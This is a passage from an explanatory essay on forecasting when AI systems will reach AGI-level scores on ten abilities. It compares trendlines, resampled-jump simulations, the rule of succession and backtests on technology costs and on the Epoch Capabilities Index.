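Pooling gives storage the same chances as mathematics, while using only its own history keeps it at 0 forever. Partial pooling is a compromise, and it is what the more successful model in Erdil and Sevilla's study of speedruns did. The forecaster assumes that each ability has its own typical jump, but that these typical jumps vary around a common average. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. The estimate for ability $i$ is

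$$\hat m_i = w\,\bar y_i + (1-w)\,\bar y, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/k}$$

Here $\bar y_i$ is the average of the ability's own $k$ past jumps, and $\bar y$ is the average for all abilities. The weight $w$ depends on $k$, on how much abilities differ in their true rates of improvement ($\tau^2$), and on how much jumps vary by luck ($\sigma^2$). The ability's own average counts for more as $k$ or $\tau^2$ grows, and for less as $\sigma^2$ grows.

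For storage, $\bar y_i$ is 0 and $\bar y$ is 3. The table shows how the weight changes its estimated jump and the date by which it would gain 5 points at that rate:

| Weight on storage's own record | Points per step | Reaches 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pooling) | 3 | August 2029 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | December 2030 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | August 2033 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | August 2041 |
| 1 (own record only) | 0 | Never |

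The forecaster can't tell from the ten jumps which row is right. With one jump per ability, the forecaster can estimate only the combined variance of 7.6 and can't divide it between $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$. A third scored system would provide a second jump for each ability. If the abilities that had jumped furthest did so again, $\tau^2$ would be large, although ceilings would complicate the comparison.

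The simulation can use the same weight by drawing from storage's own record with probability $w$ and from the pool otherwise. With $w = 0.5$, storage still has fewer than 5 points after three steps in 55 percent of the histories, so the median crossing date for the total can't be earlier than March 2035.

But a hierarchical model like this describes storage as an ability that improves slowly. If storage needs a breakthrough, its score may stay at 0 for years and then rise by 6 points at once. In that case, the forecaster has to estimate the probability of an event that hasn't happened yet.

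### The rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* gives such a probability. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed trials. After $n$ trials without a success, the chance that the next one succeeds is therefore $1/(n+2)$.

In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, adapted the rule to forecast AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the original rule gives strange results. Suppose each year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, often considered the start of AI research, counts as a trial. After 65 failures by 2021, the rule gives a 1 in 67 chance of AGI in the following year, which seems reasonable. But it also implies that the people at the conference should have expected a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten years.

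Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the probability $p$ of success in the first trial, and a number $v$ of "virtual successes", which determines how firmly to hold on to that first estimate. After $n$ failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

$$\frac{v}{v/p+n}$$

If $p$ is 1 percent, 100 failures lower the chance to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

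He called the result a *semi-informative prior*, because it uses some general knowledge about research but none about how AI works. He based $p$ on how often comparable efforts had succeeded, such as ambitious technologies that scientists were trying to build, inventions that changed society, and famous mathematical conjectures. This choice affected the forecast more than any other. His central estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

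The same formula works for storage. Suppose that a success is a jump of at least 5 points, which three of the ten past jumps were, so $p$ is 30 percent. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 counts as one failure. These are the chances that storage still hasn't had its breakthrough:

| After | Always 30% | Ten virtual successes | One virtual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 70% | 71% | 77% |
| 2 steps | 49% | 51% | 63% |
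| 3 steps | 34% | 37% | 53% |
| 4 steps | 24% | 27% | 45% |

The jump simulation keeps the chance of a large jump at 30 percent, no matter how many times one fails to occur. With one virtual success, each failure instead counts as evidence that the problem is hard, so very long delays become more likely.

The 30 percent figure depends on which abilities storage is compared with. Three of the four abilities that started at 0 gained at least 4 points, but two of those three were the newly added senses, vision and hearing. Only reasoning is much like storage. Laplace's rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at 60 percent after two successes in three trials, 50 percent after one success in two, and 33 percent after a single failure.

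Epoch AI notes that jump simulation ignores how close researchers are to success and doesn't make sense when they know what fraction of the work is done. It is therefore a poor choice for vision or hearing, where GPT-5 has partial scores, and better suited to storage, which has no score to extrapolate from.

The essay *Continual Learning* takes the stricter view that the lack of measurable progress on storage makes it impossible to predict when AGI will arrive. This is a fair criticism of extrapolation. A probability from the rule of succession is still better than assuming 0 or 30 percent without noticing, but it depends almost entirely on the choice of $p$ and $v$.

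### Jumps that depend on the room left

The simulation also uses the same list of jumps for an ability that scores 3 as for one that scores 9, and then discards any points above the ceiling. An alternative is to record each jump as a share of the points the ability was missing. Mathematics gained all 6 of its missing points, reasoning gained 7 of 10, and working memory gained 2 of 8. The average share across the ten abilities is 44.5 percent.

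Resampling these shares hardly changes the expected total, which is 76 after one step and 87 after two, compared with 76.5 and 88 in the original simulation. But storage does much better. It has fewer than 5 points in 50 percent of histories after one step, instead of 70 percent, and in 9 percent after three, instead of 17.5 percent. This is because the 6-point jump in mathematics closed its whole gap, and a jump that closes the whole gap in storage adds 10 points. It is unclear whether the jump in mathematics is better described as a gain of 6 points or as a gain of everything that was missing.

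*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers a more principled version. It assumes that a model has an underlying capability $C$ and that its score on a benchmark of difficulty $D$ follows an S-curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. The same gain in capability then produces different jumps depending on the starting score. A gain that takes an ability from 5 to 8.2 points would take another from 1 to 3.3, and a third from 8 to 9.5. A forecaster could resample the gains in capability and convert them back to points.

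The formula doesn't work for scores of 0 or 10, which would imply infinitely low or high capability, and six of the ten abilities have at least one such score. Replacing 0 with 0.25 gives reasoning a gain of 4.5 on the capability scale, but replacing it with 0.05 gives 6.1. So a more realistic curve adds another arbitrary choice, the value used in place of 0 or 10.

### Compute, effort and a changing pace

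Each step in the simulation covers a fixed amount of time, but AI progress depends on companies using more computing power and hiring more researchers. If either grows faster or slower than it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, future jumps should change too.

Davidson's work shows how much the definition of a trial can matter. He counted trials by calendar years, by each 1 percent increase in the total amount of AI research, and by each 1 percent increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. His central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4, 8 and 15 percent, respectively. They differ mainly because the definitions give different numbers of trials per year. Computing power was growing fast enough to give many trials a year, while the calendar gives only one.

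A jump simulation could define a step as a certain increase in training compute. It would then need a forecast of compute, which has its own uncertainty, but a slowdown in investment would at least delay the predicted gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* similarly warns that its own trendline doesn't include the causes of progress and so can't show when they might weaken.

Recent forecasts, however, have mostly underestimated AI progress. In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if past trends continued. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the progress he projected was too slow, even though critics had accused him of believing the AI companies' hype.

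The simulation can include a changing pace simply by drawing the length of a step once for each simulated history. Suppose it is 1, 1.5 or 2.4 years with equal probability. The chance that the total reaches 95 by the end of 2028 is then 22 percent, compared with 0.1 percent when every step takes 2.4 years. By the end of 2030 it is 53 percent instead of 13 percent. The three lengths and their probabilities are again judgements.

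### Khoja's three kinds of advance

Khoja's forecast relies on judgement from the start. Khoja and Hiscott divide advances in AI into three kinds: business-as-usual research and engineering, which brings steady improvements; "standard breakthroughs", such as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models; and paradigm shifts on the scale of pretrained Transformers, which underlie today's language models. They then consider which kind each missing ability needs.

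They expect business-as-usual work to be enough for every ability except storage, but their reasons vary. In hearing, they think the main problem is low priority, because a startup, Sesame AI, makes far better voice models than the leading companies do. In working memory, they point to the rise from GPT-4o's 38.8 percent to GPT-5's 59.7 percent on a test of remembering spatial layouts. In reasoning, they blame perception for many of the lost points, since top models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given the puzzles as text.

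Khoja and Hiscott's case is weakest for vision. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Researchers such as Yann LeCun have argued that understanding the physical world may need more fundamental advances. Khoja and Hiscott reply that general progress tends to improve many abilities, so a large improvement wouldn't surprise them. Their reply depends on either something like the deep world or a company deciding to pay for the improvement.

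They expect a standard breakthrough to be enough for storage. Models can imitate memory by keeping a long record of the conversation in their context window, but this isn't practical over weeks or months. A real solution might involve changing the model as it learns. They consider storage the most uncertain of the gaps, but note that the leaders of several AI companies were talking about the problem by August 2025. The list of jumps ends that same month, so it can't reflect this attention.

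Khoja doesn't seem to have revised his forecast of 50 percent by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by the end of 2030. He repeated both percentages in his later, undated note to Khoja and Hiscott, but wrote the threshold as 95 or more instead of the article's "above 95%". The difference matters for the jump simulation but hardly at all for a human forecaster.

It would be natural to think that Khoja's dates are so much earlier than the simulation's because he is more optimistic about storage. The simulation can test this by replacing some of the draws with his judgements. These are the shares of histories that reach 95 with steps of 2.4 years:

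| Assumption | January 2028 | May 2030 | October 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities draw jumps | 0.1% | 13% | 52% |
| Storage gets full marks, the rest draw jumps | 2% | 34% | 74% |
| The other nine get full marks, storage draws jumps | 30% | 63% | 82.5% |

The median date stays in October 2032 if storage is solved completely, but moves to May 2030 if the other nine abilities are solved instead. Most of the disagreement is therefore about those nine ordinary abilities.

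If the steps in the last row take 1.5 years instead, 63 percent of the histories reach 95 by August 2028 and 82.5 percent by February 2030. This is fairly close to Khoja's forecast, although there is no sign that he reasoned this way. It also requires nine abilities to reach full marks. If five of them each had a 90 percent chance of doing so by a given date, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of all five doing so would be only 59 percent. That chance would be higher if the abilities were strongly correlated or if a few missing points were allowed.

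Khoja's two percentages also imply that the yearly chance of success rises over time. A 50 percent chance between the article's publication in October 2025 and the end of 2028 works out to about 20 percent a year. Going from 50 to 80 percent over the next two years requires about 37 percent a year. Under the rule of succession, by contrast, the chance falls after every failure.

A rising chance makes sense if companies know roughly what to build and need time to finish it. But if nobody knows how to give a model lasting memory, a forecaster should become less optimistic after several more years without success.

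## How both methods do on past data

*Backtesting* a method means using it to forecast the later part of a historical record from the earlier part, then comparing the forecast with what happened. This isn't possible with the ten capability scores, because hiding GPT-5 leaves only GPT-4, and calculating a slope or a jump takes at least two systems. Evidence of how well the two methods forecast has to come from measures with longer histories.

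### What a fair backtest needs

The forecaster may use only what someone could have known at the time. This rule is easy to break by accident. A forecaster who picks a type of curve after seeing the whole history has used the later data, even if they fit the curve only to data up to the cut-off date. Testing a method only on technologies that turned out well, or on scores that were revised later, also breaks the rule.

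The test also has to cover as long a period as the real forecast, because a method can do well over two months and fail over three years. It should compare the method with a very simple forecast, such as no change, because a small error means little if the simple forecast's error is also small. It should check the ranges as well as the central forecasts. Over many forecasts, about nine in ten results should fall inside the 90 percent intervals.

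A common design is the *expanding window*. The forecaster fits the method to the earliest scores, predicts the later ones, adds some of those later scores to the fit, and repeats. This produces many forecasts from one history, but they overlap. If progress suddenly speeds up in 2024, every forecast made before then will miss in the same direction, so a hundred such misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

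### Costs of 53 technologies

The most thorough test of this kind used product costs rather than AI scores. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for products such as transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer, and tried to forecast them. They used the logarithm of cost, which turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line.

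Their model is a *random walk with drift*. Each value is the previous one plus an average change $\mu$, called the drift, plus a random shock $n_t$:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

If a technology follows a fixed trendline, a bad year has no lasting effect, and the next value should be back near the line. A random walk accumulates shocks instead, so a technology that falls behind continues from its new position. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average than a fitted line, especially over short periods.

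To estimate the drift from the last $m$ changes, the forecaster averages them. Everything in between cancels, which leaves

$$\hat\mu = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is $y_t + \hat\mu\tau$. If $\hat K$ is the typical size of one year's shock, estimated from the same $m$ changes, then the expected squared error is

$$\hat K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)\times\frac{m-1}{m-3}$$

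The $\tau$ in the brackets comes from future shocks, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The $\tau^2/m$ comes from error in the estimated drift. This second term grows faster with time than the first, but shrinks with a longer history. The fraction at the end corrects for estimating the size of the shocks as well.

Here is the typical error (the square root of the formula) as a multiple of $\hat K$:

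| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

The formula works only if $m$ is more than 3, which requires at least five scores, so it can't be used on the two totals of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Farmer and Lafond then forecast up to 20 years ahead from each possible year in the past, using only the six years of costs up to that year. This produced 6,391 forecasts. Because many of these forecasts overlap, they also ran the procedure on artificial histories generated by their own model to see how much the results could vary by chance.

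The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because good years tend to follow good years. When Farmer and Lafond let each change carry over 63 percent of the previous year's shock (a correlation of about 0.45 between neighbouring changes), the size and spread of the errors both matched the predictions. But they chose 63 percent to make the errors match, and averaging the technologies' own estimates gives only about 25 percent. They found little sign of heavy tails.

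Errors also fell steadily as the history lengthened from 4 changes to 16, which suggests that the drifts were fairly stable, so old data were still useful. If AI progress were like this, a forecaster should use the longest history available instead of matching its length to the forecast's as Hilton recommends for time horizons.

Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. The typical yearly shock was roughly three-quarters of the yearly improvement. With shocks of that size and five past changes, a five-year forecast would typically miss by about 2.4 years' worth of progress, or 3.4 if the squared errors are doubled. A planner could still use a forecast with an error that large.

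The test uses hindsight in choosing its technologies. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of the original 66 technologies because they showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole history. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster halfway through these histories wouldn't have known which technologies to leave out. AI benchmarks raise the same problem, since people mostly extrapolate the ones on which models are improving.

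The usual alternative to extrapolating costs over time is Wright's law, which relates costs to the total number of units ever produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one method forecast too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount, so averaging the two would remove little of the error. Two AI forecasts made from the same scores could also share an error, so agreement between them is limited evidence that either is right.

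### A line in the middle, jumps around it

The random walk with drift combines trendline fitting and jump simulation. Its central forecast is a straight line with the same slope as the line through the first and last scores. The uncertainty around that line comes from the changes from each score to the next. If the forecaster draws future changes from the past ones instead of from a bell curve, the random walk becomes a jump simulation.

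So on a measure without a ceiling, the trendline and the simulation should have nearly the same centre. Their crossing dates for the ten abilities were years apart mainly because the simulation stopped each ability at 10 points. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, which have no such ceiling, so their results don't help much in deciding how to handle one.

The basic simulation reproduces the formula's $\tau$ term but leaves out $\tau^2/m$, because resampling from a fixed list treats the average of the observed jumps as the true pace. With five past jumps and five steps to forecast, the two terms are equal, so the simulation includes only half the variance it should. Drawing a new list at the start of each simulated history, as suggested in the previous section, puts back most of the missing half.

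### Six ways to forecast AI benchmarks

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested forecasts of language models' benchmark scores. They started from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. They then either predicted the score directly with an S-curve or first predicted a measure of general ability and used that to predict the score. One measure was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two models. The other, PC-1, was the main pattern shared by a model's scores on several benchmarks.

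They sorted 38 models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the first and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors for the best models at each point, averaged over six benchmarks and converted to percentage points:

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
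| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods use only the release date and an intermediate measure that rises in a straight line. That is encouraging for trendlines, because release dates are public and companies now rarely disclose training compute. But using Elo as the intermediate measure gave the second-best result from dates and the worst from compute. That difference may well be noise, since few models were the best of their time and some test periods lasted only two months. There is also no comparison with a forecast of no change, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy came from the short periods.

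Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo to forecast AI agents' scores on three tests: SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), Cybench (security exercises) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where a score of 1 is the expert baseline). "Simple" means every model ran in the same basic software, and "best" means the highest publicly reported results.

| Test and set-up | Forecast for January 2026 | Target | Target reached |
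|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, simple | 54% | 90% | January 2028 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, best | 87% | 90% | March 2026 |
| Cybench, simple | 55% | 90% | June 2027 |
| Cybench, best | 66% | 90% | December 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1 | December 2026 |

Resampling the data 10,000 times gave a range of dates. The 95 percent interval for the best set-up on SWE-Bench Verified runs from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench it runs from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that almost any outcome this decade would be consistent with it.

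Pimpale and colleagues expected their forecasts to be too low, because most of their data came from before reasoning models. But on SWE-Bench Verified, their forecast for the best setup seems to have been slightly too high. Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a few points short of the 87 percent forecast for January. The error was about as small as in the backtest, even though the forecast covered a much longer period. The simple forecast is harder to check, because doing so requires running newer models in the same basic software.

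A score just below the ceiling can also depend as much on the test as on the models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes rapid gains on coding benchmarks in 2025 and growing doubts about benchmark reliability. If a test contains faulty questions, an S-curve that levels off at 100 percent will forecast scores that no model can reach without cheating.

### A backtest on the Epoch Capabilities Index

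The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score without a ceiling, and its history is fairly long, so it allows a direct trial of both methods. These were the record-holders up to the end of 2024, in Epoch AI's edition of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Released | Score | Jump | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.19 | | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.51 | 0.32 | 352 |
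| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.61 | 1.10 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.80 | 1.19 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.00 | 1.20 | 38 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.64 | 6.64 | 84 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 96 |

The latest record in that edition belongs to Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.48 on its release on 9 June 2026. Suppose a forecaster had tried to predict that score, first in June 2024 with five records and then in December 2024 with seven. (The calculations are worked examples, not published forecasts.)

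| Forecast made | Method | Forecast for June 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Line through first and last records | 136 | −27 |
| June 2024 | Jumps, 6 steps at the past pace of records | 136 | −27 |
| June 2024 | Jumps, 13 steps as actually happened | 142 | −20 |
| December 2024 | Line through first and last records | 156 | −6 |
| December 2024 | Jumps, 5 steps at the past pace of records | 156 | −6 |
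| December 2024 | Jumps, 11 steps as actually happened | 173 | +10 |
| December 2024 | Line through the latest two records | 177 | +14 |

The figures for jumps are averages over the simulated histories. As expected, they match the line through the first and last records when simulated records occur at the same pace as past ones.

The forecasts from June 2024 were much too low, and their ranges were too narrow to include the actual score. The largest jump in the list was 1.20, so even with the true number of later records, no simulated history could pass 146. Nine in ten ended between about 140 and 145. A least-squares line through the five records gives 133, with a 95 percent prediction interval of about 10 points either way. That interval is much wider than the simulation's, but its upper end is still 19 points below the actual score.

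New records came every 55 days on average instead of every 116, and the average jump was 2.5 points instead of just under 1. Together, these changes made progress 5.5 times as fast, at 16.5 points a year instead of 3.

The next jump after the June forecast, to o1-mini, was more than five times as large as any in the list. Adding a little noise to the draws wouldn't have produced a jump that large, but a heavy-tailed distribution could have.

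Both methods did much better six months later, after two more records. The simulation's list now contained two large jumps, and about a fifth of its histories reached at least 162.5 by June 2026. This success was partly luck, because two errors offset each other. Later jumps averaged only 1.8 points, compared with 2.7 in the list, but records came more than twice as often as before. A forecaster who had known the true number of coming records would have predicted 173, which was further off.

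The line through the latest two records was off in the opposite direction from the June forecasts because it extended the unusually fast pace of late 2024. The forecast is also sensitive to the line's starting point. OpenAI released o1-preview on the same day as o1-mini, and o1-preview scored slightly lower, at 135.77. Starting from o1-preview instead of o1-mini raises the forecast from 177 to 181.

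GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 167 in September 2026, extends the test by three months. For that date, the June 2024 line gives 137, resampled jumps with the true number of records give at most 147, and the line from o1-preview through o1 gives 188.

### How much one year's pause matters

The slow pace before June 2024 comes almost entirely from the gap after GPT-4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for about a year and that no later model has led for as long. Without GPT-4, the other four records rise by 11.4 points a year, and the line through the first and last of them reaches 152 in June 2026. That is still 10 points too low, but the error is less than half as large as when GPT-4 is included.

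GPT-4's long lead looks like an exception in hindsight, but a forecaster in June 2024 could just as easily have treated that spring's three quick records as the exception, since they covered less than four months.

A longer history would also have helped. In another analysis, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021, warning that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts progress before April 2024 at about 8 points a year on this longer record. Continuing at that pace from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score gives 146 for June 2026, which is closer than 136 but still 17 points too low.

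### The index keeps rewriting its past

None of these is a true forecast test, because nobody had these scores in June 2024. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, which didn't exist then, at 150. The index also estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so results from later models can change the scores of earlier ones.

The changes can be large enough to alter a backtest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, lists a single Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, at 132.32, which makes it the record-holder ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer edition lists a May version at 127.17 and a September version at 132.69, and neither set a record.

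With the older edition, the line through the first and last records up to June 2024 gives 143 for June 2026 instead of 136. The largest jump in the list is 4.0 instead of 1.2, and the highest total that 13 resampled jumps could reach is 184 instead of 146. Changing one model's date and score therefore brought an outcome within the simulation's range that had been outside it.

Even within one edition, the early jumps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The 90 percent interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, while the total rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 3.8 points. A simulation that resamples these jumps is therefore partly resampling measurement error.

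### Could a forecaster have spotted the change of pace?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, also includes a backtest. It extends a line through the best models up to September 2024 and finds that progress over the next year was slightly faster than the line predicted. The date was deliberately unfavourable, since reasoning models set every later record. This line did better than the June 2024 one above because it used a longer history and forecast only one year ahead.

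The same paper tests whether a forecaster could detect an acceleration soon after it begins. The procedure fits a line with one bend and raises an alarm if the slope after the bend is at least twice the slope before it. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when the simulated pace never changed, it raised an alarm 38 percent of the time, and up to 54 percent in the worst conditions, so a forecaster who adopted the new pace at every alarm would often mistake noise for an acceleration.

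On the real data, the procedure put the bend in April 2024, with a slope 1.95 times as steep afterwards. That is just below the threshold, so the procedure would not have raised an alarm. Epoch AI's later analysis found a bend in the same month, with progress rising from about 8 to about 15 points a year.

The 2026 edition divides the models by type instead of by date. Record-setting reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning. This fits Epoch AI's earlier finding that separate lines for the two types predicted best on three of four measures. Epoch AI mainly compared the forecasts by their error over the next six months. Several curves that bend upwards did about as well as the two lines on individual measures.

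The two-line model also benefited from hindsight. Each fit used only past data, but Epoch AI chose to separate reasoning models after it was clear how much they mattered. A forecaster in the summer of 2024, before o1-mini, would have had no reasoning models to fit a second line to.

Once the faster pace was established, extrapolation worked again, at least briefly. In late 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year on its own scale (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about 13 points a year on the index (range 11 to 16), when converted using the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The 14 points measured since then fall within that range.

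Astra provides a cleaner test, because Epoch AI's trendline used data as of 1 September 2026 and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The trendline gives 165.3 for the release date, with a 90 percent interval from 162 to 171, so Astra's score of 167 is well inside the interval. But the previous record was less than three months old, and a forecast over such a short period mostly tests whether the pace has just changed.

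Longer forecasts remain untested. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extends its trend to about 4.4 units in October 2028, or roughly 192 on the index. Epoch AI's newer line gives 195 for the same month. This agreement offers little reassurance because the two largely share their data, and the same is true when two methods of forecasting solar prices agree.

### No head-to-head test on separate abilities

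No one seems to have published a comparison of trendlines and jump simulation on scores for separate abilities. Epoch AI and Pimpale and colleagues tested different curves and routes, but not resampled jumps. Erdil and Sevilla predicted the size of the next improvement on many AI benchmarks, but each benchmark had its own history, and they didn't combine the results into a total where each part has a maximum score.

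The backtest on the index can't fill this gap, because the index is a single score without a ceiling and most of the differences between the two methods don't show up on such a score. The backtest can't show whether pooling jumps across abilities works better than fitting a separate trendline to each ability, or how often one slow-improving ability limits the total.

A test on the ten abilities would need at least three graded systems, two to provide the jumps and one to check the forecast. Grading GPT-4o, if it is still available, would be enough to start. The forecaster could then set aside GPT-5's scores and predict them from those of the other two systems. But the ten errors would all come from one release, so they would count as far fewer than ten independent errors.
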